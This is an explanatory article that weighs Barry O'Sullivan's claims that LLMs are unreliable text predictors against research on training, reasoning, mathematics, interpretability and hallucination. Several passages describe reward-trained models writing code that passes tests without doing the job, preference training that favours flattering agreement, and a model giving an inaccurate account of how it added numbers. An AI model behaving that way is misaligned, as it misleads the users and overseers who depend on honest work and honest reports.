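# Barry O'Sullivan on ChatGPT, AI hype and the limits of large language models

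## Barry O'Sullivan and how language models produce text

Barry O'Sullivan is a professor of computer science at University College Cork (UCC) in Ireland and a regular commentator on artificial intelligence (AI) in the Irish press and before the Irish parliament. In *Thinking about thinking machines*, an interview for the technology site TechCentral.ie, Walsh (2023) called him "likely Ireland's best-known AI researcher". Since late 2022, much of his commentary has been about large language models (LLMs). An LLM is a neural network that developers train on very large amounts of text and that then generates text piece by piece. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, often billions in an LLM. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, runs on an LLM, as do rivals such as Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude.

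O'Sullivan holds that chatbots like ChatGPT predict text without understanding it, and that their answers are unreliable as a result. In his view, the companies that sell them, along with many journalists and governments, promise more than the technology delivers. He thinks the public needs AI literacy, which means knowing enough about how AI works and how it fails to use it sensibly and judge claims about it. Much of his argument depends on a technical description of what a large language model does, which is right in outline but leaves out a later stage of training that has become more important since 2023.

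### A background in constraints

O'Sullivan's research is largely in constraint programming, a branch of AI in which a person writes down the rules a solution must obey and a program searches for a solution that breaks none of them. Systems that learn from data instead pick up patterns from examples. His University College Cork profile lists a grant for timetabling at the Health Service Executive, which runs Ireland's public health service. In a hospital roster, for example, no nurse can work two shifts at once, and every ward needs a minimum staff each night. Given enough time, a complete solver either returns a roster that satisfies all the rules or shows that none exists. An LLM offers no such guarantee, which may be part of why O'Sullivan flatly told Walsh in 2023 that chatbots "can't reason". He has also worked with machine learning, and one of his 2026 papers uses reinforcement learning,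 a form of training by reward, to schedule jobs on parallel machines.

He has also worked on AI policy, as vice chair of the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI from 2018 to 2020 and as a member of the Irish government's AI Advisory Council since January 2024. In his opening statement at a 2024 hearing in the Irish parliament (transcript: Oireachtas, *Protection of Children in the Use of Artificial Intelligence*), he credited the expert group with proposing a risk-based approach to regulation and said that the EU's AI Act builds strongly on the group's work.

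O'Sullivan's newest post dates from June 2026. University College Cork's *UCC anchors new frontier research network 'Rinn', leading key centres* (2026) names him as the university's lead for Rinn Artificial Intelligence, a €121.7 million research programme that UCC runs with four other Irish universities. Ken Brown, a colleague in the same school, leads it with him at Cork. O'Sullivan said the aim was for the centre to rank among the world's largest in AI and data science. The Irish Human Rights and Equality Commission (IHREC) puts the research funding he has helped to win or oversee at more than €750 million. So he criticises AI hype while having a professional stake in AI doing well, though not in LLMs in particular.

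### Scores, probabilities and one word at a time

In a keynote to about 300 business people in Cork on 4 November 2025, O'Sullivan said, "Generative AI systems are at their core, text prediction systems," according to University College Cork's *AI optimism has turned into an over-hyping of the technology* (2025). Generative AI is AI that produces text, images, sound or video. In *ChatGPT is not your friend*, an essay for the Irish Examiner newspaper, O'Sullivan put it more loosely, saying that the models have learned from their training text which strings of words usually appear together.

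Software first splits the user's text into tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks from a fixed list, typically tens or hundreds of thousands of entries long. A common word such as "Dublin" may be a single token, while a rare name is usually split into several. The model's neural network takes in all the tokens so far, up to some maximum length, and runs them through many layers of arithmetic to produce one score for every token on the list. A score can be any number, positive or negative, and a higher score makes its token more likely to come next.

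A formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If the scores are z₁, z₂ and so on up to zₙ, the probability of token i is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₙ))

where exp(z) is the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power z. The exponential makes every value positive, and dividing by the total makes the values add up to one.

Suppose the text so far is "The capital of Ireland is", and only three tokens are possible, with invented scores of 3 for Dublin, 1 for Cork and 0 for Galway. The exponentials of these scores are about 20.09, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 23.80. Dividing each by that total gives Dublin about 84%, Cork 11% and Galway 4%. Only the gaps between scores matter, so adding ten to all three would not change the probabilities. A token that scores one point higher than another is about 2.7 times as likely, and Dublin, which scores two points higher than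 Cork, is about 7.4 times as likely.

The program then draws a token at random according to these probabilities. With the numbers above it would write "Cork" about eleven times in a hundred, as fluently as it writes "Dublin". Developers can sharpen or flatten the odds by dividing all the scores by a number called the temperature before applying softmax. At a temperature of 0.5 Dublin rises to 98%. At 2 it drops to 63%, and Cork climbs to 23%. (A current model would put Dublin so far ahead that Cork would hardly ever come up. The small gap here just keeps the arithmetic visible.)

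The program adds each token it draws to the text and runs the whole calculation again on the longer text, until it draws a special token that marks the end. An early mistake can therefore lead to others. Once the program has written that Cork is the capital, the network computes its next scores from text containing that error, and a sentence about Cork's parliament buildings becomes more likely.

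In the 2023 interview, Walsh said that chatbots make "probabilistic assessments of what is the correct word order". This is slightly inaccurate, because a language model selects each word from its entire vocabulary rather than arranging a given set of words.

The scores come from training. Developers give the network existing text and have it assign probabilities to the possible next tokens. The penalty is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually follows. In the example, the penalty is −ln 0.84, or about 0.17, if the text continues with "Dublin", and about 2.17 if it continues with "Cork". An algorithm then slightly changes the network's adjustable numbers so that the penalty would be a little smaller next time, and repeats this over trillions of tokens.

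The penalty depends only on what the text contains. A joke website that names Cork as the capital raises Cork's score, and an encyclopaedia lowers it again. Training favours true statements only to the extent that people have mostly written true things, or that true things are easier to predict. This supports O'Sullivan's statement about chatbots that "whether the text is true or false means nothing to them", at least for this first stage of training. It does not settle what a network must represent internally to predict well, which is the central question in the dispute about understanding.

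### Training after text prediction

After this first stage of training, in which it learns to predict text, a model is still poor at conversation. It may follow a question with five more, because lists of questions are common in its training text. Developers turn it into a chatbot through post-training, which is further training guided by human preferences or results on checkable tasks.

To train an LLM on human preferences, developers have it write two answers to the same request and ask a person to pick the better one. They use many thousands of these choices to train a second network, the reward model, to give each answer a score. They fit the scores so that softmax, applied to the two answers' scores, predicts the person's choice. If answer A scores 2 and answer B scores 1, for example, people should prefer A about 73% of the time. Developers then adjust the LLM to write answers with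 higher scores, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. Without that penalty, the LLM can end up producing odd text that the reward model scores highly but no person would like. Some newer methods skip the reward model and adjust the LLM directly from the comparisons.

Preference training optimizes for approval, which usually goes with accuracy, except when the person judging cannot check the answer or simply enjoys being agreed with. O'Sullivan's essay also describes the chatbot as "trying to find a response that the user will be satisfied with". This fits preference training much better than text prediction, so the essay in effect describes two stages of training as if they were one.

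Models can also be trained on problems whose answers a program can check, so the training signal doesn't depend on human approval or resemblance to existing text. The model might make sixteen attempts at an equation with a known answer, or at a piece of code that must pass a set of tests. A program marks the attempts. If four are right, training makes the token choices in those four more probable and the choices in the other twelve less so. Mathematics and coding have gained so much from this method because it needs tasks that a program can mark. It can go wrong when the model produces code that passes the tests without doing the job.

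After either kind of post-training, the model still produces scores, softmax turns them into probabilities, and the program draws one token at a time. But the probabilities now reflect which choices earned reward, rather than estimating what someone on the internet would have written next. "Text prediction system" is still a fair name for the loop that produces the output, but it describes what developers have trained the system to do less and less accurately.

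A reasoning model is an LLM that writes out intermediate steps before it gives its answer. An ordinary LLM asked for 17 × 24 with no working has to determine the first digit of the answer in a single pass through the network. A reasoning model can first write that 17 × 20 is 340, then that 17 × 4 is 68, then that the two make 408. Each line joins the text from which the network computes the next token, so the model can use its earlier results, and writing more steps allows more computation. Developers produce this behaviour largely by training models on problems whose answers can be checked. Attempts that split up the problem or correct a mistake reach the right answer more often, so training makes both more common. Many chatbots can also run a calculator or a web search, and the software adds the result to the text before the model continues.

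O'Sullivan told Walsh that language models "can't really do mathematics" eleven months before OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, so he was talking about an earlier kind of model.

### What O'Sullivan said, and when

Parts of the argument are older than ChatGPT. In an interview with the Business Post (2021), O'Sullivan complained that systems that learn from data have no common sense, which in AI research means everyday knowledge of how the world works, including what causes what. Insight Centre's *Read Prof Barry O'Sullivan in the Sunday Business Post* (2021) dates the interview to 26 September 2021, fourteen months before ChatGPT was released.

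By 2025 O'Sullivan was talking at least as much about the people who promote AI as about AI itself. The Irish Examiner's *Climate change a bigger threat to humanity than 'science fiction' predictions*, which University College Cork's *Media coverage* list dates to 3 November 2025, reports his forecast for superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. In the newspaper's *How safe is my job in the AI age?*, which the same list dates to 14 December, he denied that generative AI leads to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do roughly the full range of intellectual tasks that people can.

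O'Sullivan went before the parliament's committee on AI on 21 April 2026. The Irish Examiner's *Approach the topic of AI with 'considerable cynicism', expert says* reported his prepared remarks the day before. VideoParliament's *Darren O'Rourke Urges Ireland to Tighten AI Risk Rules* (2026) includes one exchange from the hearing, in a transcript without speaker labels. In that exchange, the reply to a question addressed to O'Sullivan includes LLMs among the things that are "potentially really harmful" and that the AI Act does not classify well.

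| Date | Occasion | Main statement |
|---|---|---|
| 26 September 2021 | Interview, Business Post | Systems based on data "lack a causal model" and have no common sense |
| 13 October 2023 | TechCentral.ie interview, Walsh | Chatbots "can't reason"; AGI is "still science fiction" |
| 13 February 2024 | Children's committee, Oireachtas | "Major obstacles still exist" to systems that compete with human abilities |
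| 2025, between May and November | Irish Examiner essay, O'Sullivan | ChatGPT does not understand its own text, and sometimes invents things |
| 3 November 2025 | Interview, Irish Examiner | No superintelligence in 20 years, "maybe not even 100" |
| 4 November 2025 | Keynote, University College Cork | Optimism about AI has become misplaced "over-hyping" |
| 14 December 2025 | Article on jobs, Irish Examiner | "There's absolutely a bubble" in AI investment |
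| 21 April 2026 | AI committee, as previewed by the Irish Examiner | The public should approach AI with "considerable cynicism" |

The prepared remarks of April 2026 repeat the "major obstacles" sentence of February 2024 almost word for word. Reasoning models appeared between the two dates, so the same claim is about two quite different generations of system.

Taken together, O'Sullivan's statements imply that LLMs do not understand what they write, so their answers are unreliable, though fluent enough that a user may not notice. Hype about nearly human machines hides both the lack of understanding and the unreliability, and the remedy is AI literacy. These claims depend on each other less than they seem to. People would need to know how chatbots fail even if the models turned out to understand a great deal, and a company can make a model with no understanding dependable for some jobs by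 checking its output with other software. Investors can also overpay for a technology that works.

O'Sullivan still praises AI in his essay, calling the technical achievement behind ChatGPT "astonishing" and AI an "overwhelming positive technology". By AI he means far more than chatbots, including satellite navigation, Netflix recommendations and Google's search engine.

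## Whether language models understand and reason

In the Cork keynote of November 2025, O'Sullivan called generative AI systems text predictors and then immediately said that they "have no understanding of what they generate" and "do not have common sense", as University College Cork reported. Two years earlier he had told Walsh that they could not reason or really do mathematics. These are separate claims, and they do not all follow from text prediction. A system could predict text and be good at mathematics, yet have no idea that ice melts. Mathematics has clear tests, common sense has rougher ones, and understanding has none that everyone accepts.

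### What follows from text prediction

Prediction training rewards a network for giving a high probability to the token that comes next, however the network arrives at it. A network could memorise the sums of all 8,100 ordered pairs of two-digit numbers. But there are about 8 × 10¹⁹ ordered pairs of ten-digit numbers, far more than any training text contains, so a network trained with the same objective that reliably predicts their sums must have learned some procedure for adding.

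Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic looked for such a procedure in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), which traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model, adds 36 and 59. They built a simplified copy of the network from components that each respond to something a person can recognise, then followed how the components affected one another. One pathway estimated the rough size of the sum, while another worked out that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the schoolbook method of carrying the one. So the network had learned to add from the sums in its training data, but it had learned to describe addition from people's explanations.

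O'Sullivan himself told the Business Post in 2021 that a cynic could say of the human brain that "we learn a complicated function" with millions or billions of inputs. If people can fit that description and still think, then calling what a language model does "text prediction" doesn't show that it can't think. Post-training weakens that inference further, because it rewards a model for correct answers as well as likely ones. O'Sullivan's description of the mechanism is accurate, but his other claims need separate evidence.

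### Reasoning and mathematics

The best-known model at the time of Walsh's interview was OpenAI's GPT-4, and its record in mathematics was mixed. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), it solved 92% of a standard set of primary-school word problems but scored only 30 out of 150 on the AMC 10, an American competition for pupils up to about 16. A blank answer sheet would have scored 37.5, because the competition gives 1.5 points for each of its 25 questions left blank. "Can't really do mathematics" was a fair summary of that second result. Some researchers were just as blunt about reasoning. Konstantine Arkoudas had published a paper called *GPT-4 Can't Reason* two months before the interview.

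Reasoning models quickly improved on earlier results. François Chollet, then at Google, had designed a set of puzzles called ARC to make memorised answers useless. The solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid in each pair into the other, and applies it to a new grid. GPT-4o solved about 5% of the puzzles in 2024, and OpenAI's reasoning model o3 solved 76% that December. The technology site Dataconomy reported that in July 2025 an experimental OpenAI model reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the top contest for school pupils. It solved five of the six problems and wrote its proofs in ordinary language, without internet access or other tools.

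In 2026 AI moved on to problems that mathematicians had failed to solve. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, say this began in May, when AI disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős that had been open for 80 years. In September OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. They can, because the fluid's speed can become infinite under a smooth outside force. In November Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced what Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, calls a stronger result, which needs no outside force.

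The famous problem in Williams's title is the Riemann hypothesis of 1859. It concerns the zeta function, which equals 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + … wherever that sum converges, and which mathematicians extend to other complex values of s. The hypothesis is that, apart from zeros at the negative even numbers, the function is zero only where the real part of s is ½. Yates (2026), in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*, explains that the hypothesis is of interest because the function is closely tied to how prime numbers are spread among the whole numbers. Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the hypothesis on 20 November 2026 in 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step of an argument.

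Volunteers checked the proof within a day. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how the Lean and Mathlib communities used two separate tools to compare Alpöge's theorem with the standard formal statement of the hypothesis, and ran the proof through several checking programs. Two of these programs have themselves been proved, relative to set theory, to be unable to accept a false proof. O'Sullivan has warned that whether text is true or false means nothing to a chatbot. The chatbot didn't need to tell the difference here, because the checkers reject a false step however plausible it looks.

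Theoretical computer science changed as fast. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson recounts in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) how Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of the VP ≠ VNP conjecture on 23 November. The conjecture is that any circuit of additions and multiplications that computes the permanent, a quantity derived from a square grid of numbers, must grow faster than any polynomial in the size of the grid. On the same day, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted an algorithm for finding a minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects all the points of a network. Its running time grows only in proportion to the number of links in the network. A method that relies on random choices achieved this in 1995, but theirs is the first to do it without them. The three researchers wrote that the main ideas were "entirely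 generated by AI".

O'Sullivan's claim that these systems can't really do mathematics is no longer true, though people still disagree about how much credit the language model deserves. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of LLMs, calls the Riemann result "truly, genuinely amazing" in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude* (2026), but thinks current AI could not have done it alone, since Alpöge steered the work for months. That seems right about Riemann, but it doesn't apply to the 372 results OpenAI released in October. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, cites a comparison by Konstantin Kakaes of Quanta Magazine, who noted that most of the October results came from a single prompt. One was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems it is impractical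 to find even slightly better approximate answers than known methods give.

A researcher interviewed by Nautilus magazine argues that the systems now proving theorems "are no longer LLMs on their own", because they work with symbolic programs, which follow explicit rules. Lean is such a program, and so are the constraint solvers of O'Sullivan's own field. The argument is partly convincing for the Riemann proof but much less so for the 2025 olympiad, where the model had no tools. It also does little to defend the 2023 claim, which was about ChatGPT and its rivals as people use them, and those products now routinely run code and call other software.

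De Toffoli and Duede object to the word "proof" because they think a proof has to be intelligible to people and give them insight. Alpöge's written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. The October papers were also hard to read. Aaronson (2026) reports in *The Mathocalypse* that Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had spent much of her career on the Unique Games Conjecture, found its proof "so horribly written that it's impossible to read it without AI help". This is a serious complaint about the purpose of mathematics, but O'Sullivan's claim was about ability, and a theorem that a machine has established is still true.

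The claim that LLMs "can't reason" is less precise. If reasoning means working through unfamiliar problems in steps and reaching correct answers, LLMs now do it, often very well. If it means drawing only valid conclusions, as a constraint solver does, then neither LLMs nor people can reason, and LLMs still need something to check their conclusions.

### Common sense and causes

In 2021 O'Sullivan told the Business Post that the lack of a causal model was "going to be a big problem because people will expect common sense reasoning". A causal model represents which things tend to occur together and what would happen if someone changed one of them.

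Suppose it rains in Cork on 30% of days, but on 80% of the days when most people carry umbrellas. A system that has learned only from daily records can use umbrellas to predict rain. But if the city hands out umbrellas on randomly chosen days, the chance of rain on those days is still 30%. In the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, P(rain | umbrellas) is 0.8 while P(rain | do(umbrellas)) is 0.3. The system can't learn from the records alone that handing out umbrellas leaves the chance of rain unchanged, because the records would look the same if umbrellas caused rain. Sound theory therefore supported O'Sullivan's position on systems that learn from passively collected measurements.

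Text is a different kind of data, because people write down what causes what and report the results of experiments. An LLM can learn from text that rain leads to umbrellas. It is less clear how well it can reason about causes when it can't rely on memory, and test scores depend heavily on whether it can. In *Causal Reasoning and Large Language Models* (2023), Kıçıman, Ness and colleagues asked GPT-4 which of two named quantities causes the other, such as altitude and temperature. It was right 97% of the time, but it could also recite part of the test set from memory. In *CLadder* (2023), Jin, Chen and colleagues generated about 10,000 yes-or-no questions from causal diagrams and supplied the probabilities, so that the model had to calculate each answer. GPT-4 got 62% right, or 70% when the prompt led it through the steps, compared with 50% for guessing. These scores predate reasoning models,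 and training on checkable answers tends to improve calculation from stated numbers.

Tests of everyday knowledge show a similar rise. HellaSwag, a test from 2019, describes an ordinary scene and offers four ways it might continue. GPT-3 chose the sensible ending 79% of the time in 2020, and GPT-4 chose it 95% of the time in 2023, about the same as people. SimpleBench, from 2024, is trickier. One of its questions describes someone dropping ice cubes into a frying pan over several minutes, gives some of the numbers only through an average, and asks how many whole cubes are left at the end of the third minute. The answer is none, because the pan is hot enough to fry an egg and the ice melts. OpenAI's o1-preview scored 42% on the test in 2024, against 84% for a small group of people. Google's Gemini 3 Pro reached 76% in November 2025.

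So O'Sullivan's flat statement that these systems "do not have common sense" was already out of date when he made it that same month. The models have a great deal of everyday knowledge, including knowledge of causes. In SimpleBench, they have trouble using that knowledge when a question is worded as if it called for a calculation.

### Parrots and an octopus

In his Irish Examiner essay, O'Sullivan calls LLMs "stochastic parrots", a phrase he credits to "a well-known research paper". The paper is *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. "Stochastic" means governed by chance. Much of the paper covers other subjects, such as the energy used in training and the prejudices in text from the internet. On meaning, Bender and her colleagues argue that a language model stitches together sequences of words according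 to how they combined in its training data, "without any reference to meaning". Readers then supply the meaning themselves, because they are used to text written by people.

The reasoning behind this comes from an earlier paper by Bender and Alexander Koller, *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). They define meaning as a relation between linguistic forms, such as written words, and something outside language, chiefly what a speaker intends to communicate. A language model is trained only on the forms, so Bender and Koller conclude that it cannot learn the relation from any amount of text, just as nobody could learn Chinese from a Chinese dictionary alone.

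They illustrate this with a story about an octopus. Two people stranded on separate islands send each other messages through an undersea cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable, learns the patterns in the messages and eventually starts replying in place of one of them. It handles small talk well, but then the other islander writes that a bear is attacking and asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. The octopus has never seen a bear or a stick, so it can't give useful advice.

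Developers no longer train language models on text alone. Many models learn from images paired with text, and post-training gives models feedback on whether their code ran or their equations balanced. Bender and Koller accepted that a system could learn meaning from text combined with another signal, to the extent that the signal carried that meaning. Their argument was about models that learn only from text, so it applies less directly to today's chatbots than to the models of 2020.

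The other weak point is the premise that form can't yield meaning. People write about a structured world, and traces of that structure end up in the text. A real language model in the octopus's position has also been trained on thousands of accounts of bears and sticks. Researchers can look inside a network to investigate how much structure it can recover from sequences of symbols.

### What researchers find inside

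Li, Hopkins and colleagues tried this with the board game Othello in *Emergent World Representations* (2023). They trained a small network of the same type as an LLM on 20 million games, each written only as a list of moves. The network never saw a board or the rules, yet its preferred next move was illegal only about once in 10,000 tries. The researchers then trained separate programs, called probes, to read the state of each square from the network's internal activity. The probes were wrong about 2% of the time, compared with 26% for an untrained network. When the researchers altered the activity that encoded a particular piece, the network's predictions switched to moves that would be legal on the altered board. This last result is the most persuasive because it shows that the network was using the board state to choose moves, whereas the probes alone might have picked up information that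 the network didn't use.

The Anthropic team made similar interventions in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. To complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model first activated components for Texas and then produced "Austin". When the researchers swapped in the components for California, it produced "Sacramento". For a rhyming couplet, the model activated candidate rhymes such as "rabbit" before it began the second line, and then wrote a line that ended with one of them. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". A model that predicts text one token at a time can evidently still plan several words ahead. The team reports that the method gave a satisfying account for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

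Other networks understand much less than their answers suggest. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Vafa, Chen and colleagues trained a network on turn-by-turn directions from New York taxi rides. It gave valid routes almost every time, but when the researchers reconstructed the street map that its answers implied, they found streets that could not exist. When they forced occasional detours, the share of valid routes fell to about two thirds.

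### Correct definitions, faulty use

Vafa also co-wrote the paper with the best evidence for O'Sullivan's side. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) argues that short exams work for people because human misunderstandings are few and orderly. A person who wrongly thinks that a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a couple of questions expose the mistake. An LLM's misunderstandings may not be so few or orderly, so a short exam might miss them.

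The researchers treat a concept as a function f that labels any example as valid (1) or invalid (0), with f* as the correct version. A keystone is a smallest set of questions S such that any human interpretation that agrees with f* on S agrees with it everywhere. An LLM has "potemkin understanding" if it gets everything in S right and still departs from f* elsewhere. (The name comes from the fake villages that Potemkin is supposed to have built to impress Catherine the Great.)

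The researchers tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. When they had to use the concepts they had defined correctly, they failed 40% of the time at producing an example and 40% of the time at editing one. They misjudged whether a given example was valid about 27% of the time. The paper reports this as 0.55 because it doubles the error rate so that pure guessing scores 1. In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, wrote lines that did not rhyme, and then, when asked, said that they did not.

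A second experiment tested consistency. A model produced an example of a concept, or a deliberate non-example, and later had to say which it was. GPT-4o contradicted itself in about 32% of cases, and the reasoning model o3-mini in under 2%. But a model can be consistent and still use concepts wrongly. DeepSeek-R1, also a reasoning model and almost as consistent as o3-mini, did no better than the others at using concepts and was joint worst at editing.

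These results count against treating a high exam score as proof of understanding. However, Mancoridis and colleagues ran no human control group, and relied on examples to argue that people who know the concepts would not make these mistakes. All the models also date from early 2025 or before, so the failure rates may be much lower now.

### What "understand" means

The studies conflict less than they seem to, because researchers use "understand" in different ways. It can mean having internal states that track what the text is about and steer the system's answers. In this sense LLMs understand some things, as the Othello and Texas findings show, and "no understanding" is false. The word can also mean being able to use a concept in all the ways a person who can define it would. The models of 2025 often fell short of this, but this kind of understanding comes in degrees and can improve from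 one model to the next.

For Bender and Koller, meaning depends on the tie between words and a speaker's intentions or the world, so better scores don't refute their view, and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis wouldn't either. The title of Aaronson (2026), *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, is a joke at the expense of the phrase "stochastic parrots". It is a fair criticism of anyone who used "parrot" to predict what LLMs would never do, but a defender of the original argument could accept every line of the proof and still deny that Claude meant anything by it. Dataconomy took a similar position on the 2025 olympiad, accepting the "incredible proficiency" but denying that it was "genuine intelligence".

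O'Sullivan does not say which meaning he has in mind. He worries in the essay that people ask chatbots for advice about their troubles, and that a tool that doesn't understand what it is saying can do harm. The meaning about applying concepts dependably is the useful one for this practical concern, so the question is how often a given model fails at a given job.

### "Major obstacles still exist"

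O'Sullivan told parliament in February 2024 that there were "major obstacles" to matching human abilities, and he repeated the sentence in remarks prepared for April 2026. His opening statement in the Oireachtas transcript doesn't name any of the obstacles, and neither do the 2026 remarks as previewed by the Irish Examiner. The later remarks came nine months after the olympiad gold but before the autumn's results in mathematics.

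The sentence names no obstacle, so no new result can prove it wrong. Aaronson (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, complains of a "neverending shell game" in which sceptics respond to each new result by asking to be woken for the next one. That may be unfair to O'Sullivan, who named obstacles on other occasions. But some of those are gone, including mathematics, which he listed in 2023, and common sense is a much smaller obstacle than it was in 2021.

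Reliability is the strongest remaining candidate. In November 2025 O'Sullivan told the Irish Examiner that it was "foolhardy" to think AI was anywhere near completing even basic, mundane tasks every time. When a member asked about AI in war at the April 2026 hearing, he replied that a system which is "99% capable" is "not adequate at all" when lives are at risk (VideoParliament, *Military AI must never decide life or death*, 2026). Small error rates also add up over long tasks. If an AI agent gets each step right 99% of the time, and any mistake ruins the job, it will finish a 100-step job only 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it will finish 90% of the time. This calculation is pessimistic, because real agents can notice and repair some mistakes, but it explains how a system can prove hard theorems, where a proof checker catches its mistakes, and still be a poor choice for unsupervised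 work in most offices, which have no similar check.

Learning is another candidate, and it comes first in the list of human abilities O'Sullivan gave the committee in 2024. A new colleague can remember a correction days later, but in the usual design an LLM's adjustable numbers stay fixed after release, so the software has to save notes and feed them back in. An article from the University of Sydney (2026) goes further and argues that today's LLM-based systems cannot make themselves smarter. In a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to work for anything people can definitely test, including building better AI.

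In the 2021 Business Post article that quoted O'Sullivan on common sense, the Oxford philosopher Stephen Rainey proposed testing a machine for general intelligence by having it come into your house and make a cup of tea. It would have to get in, find the kitchen and draw many small inferences along the way. The theorems of 2026 are not evidence for or against a machine's ability to handle such tasks in the physical world.

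## Unreliable answers and the call for AI literacy

O'Sullivan's essay "ChatGPT is not your friend" is mainly about advice. He thinks it unwise to use chatbots as therapists, as some people now do, because a chatbot tends to tell people what they want to hear, whether or not it is true. He compares chatbots to Dan Clancy, Pat Shortt's character in the Irish television comedy *Killinaskully*. Dan sits between his friends in Jacksie's Bar and has an earnest answer for everything. He may make up a few details, but he means no harm. If asked, he would close his eyes and recite the answer in the style of Padraig Pearse, a poet and leader of the 1916 Rising.

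The comparison works well for tone, since Dan presumably sounds the same whether or not he knows the answer. But Dan's friends have known him for years and can judge how far to trust him. Someone using a chatbot has less basis for that judgment, because the same model can be excellent on tax law and wrong about a local councillor, all in the same tone. The comparison therefore understates how hard it is to judge a chatbot's answers. It also understates what chatbots can do, since they can draw on far more information than Dan and many of them can look things up.

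### Why models guess

O'Sullivan blames hallucinations, the plausible falsehoods that language models produce, on the models' lack of understanding. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) offers a different explanation in two parts, one covering training to predict text and the other covering what follows that training.

Kalai and colleagues show that if 20% of the birthdays in a model's training text appear exactly once, a model trained only to predict text should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing, who found that the number of items seen only once in a sample indicates how much remains unseen. If 20 of the first 100 butterflies in a net are the only ones of their species, the chance that the next butterfly belongs to a new species is about 20%. A model can't work out a birthday that its training text never gave,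 because birthdays follow no pattern. It has still learned that a date usually follows "was born on", so it supplies one, and 364 of the 365 possible dates are wrong. Models rarely get capital cities wrong, since the text mentions them over and over.

The birthday result is a special case of a more general one. Imagine a test in which half the statements are true and half are false ones picked at random. The model acts as judge, and a statement counts as "true" if the model gives it a probability above a set threshold. Kalai and colleagues prove that

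share of errors in what the model writes ≥ 2 × share of statements it misjudges − |V|/|E| − δ

where |V| is the number of valid statements, |E| is the number of erroneous ones, and δ measures how far the model's probabilities above the threshold are out of line with the training text. Both corrections are usually small. A model that misjudges 10% of the test will therefore make errors in nearly 20% of what it writes, or more.

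The proof assumes that the training text contains no mistakes, so real models should do worse. It doesn't depend on the model working one word at a time, which the paper points out human speakers also do, or on a lack of understanding. Someone who understands birthdays perfectly still can't work out a stranger's, but can admit to not knowing it.

Post-training could teach models to do the same, and partly does. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests reward guessing instead. Most give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Even a guess with a 1% chance of being right earns 0.01 points on average, while abstaining earns 0, so guessing never scores worse. Developers choose between versions of a model partly by such scores.

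As a remedy, they propose penalising wrong answers and stating the penalty in the question. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong answer loses 3, a model that is 60% sure would score 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 on average by answering, so it should abstain. A model that is 80% sure would score 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2, so it should answer. The break-even point is 75%. For any penalty L it is L/(1 + L), so answering is worthwhile above 50% confidence with a penalty of 1, but only above 90% with a penalty of 9.

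Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tried this on four leading models from late 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. The models abstained more often as the stakes rose, but not nearly often enough. All four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so a program that answered "I don't know" to every question would have beaten them. The team also tried a simple fix, in which the model answers twice and abstains if the two answers disagree. This improved scores when the question stated the penalty. On the ordinary version of the test, it reduced errors but also lowered accuracy, so a developer trying to maximize accuracy would have rejected it.

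Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI, and blaming public tests is somewhat convenient for an AI company, since it can reward its own models however it likes. The arithmetic is still sound. The 2025 paper also cites earlier findings that a model's internal activity carries signals about whether its answer is correct, which counts against O'Sullivan's statement that truth and falsehood mean nothing to these systems. A model often has some of the information it would need to withhold a wrong answer, but its training hasn't made it use that information reliably.

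### Error rates in 2026

The testing firm Artificial Analysis runs a test that does penalise guessing. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of factual questions from six fields, of the kind a professional might ask. The main score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so a model loses no points for declining to answer. In November 2025 the best model, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8, and only two others scored above zero. Nearly all the models therefore gave at least as many wrong answers as right ones.

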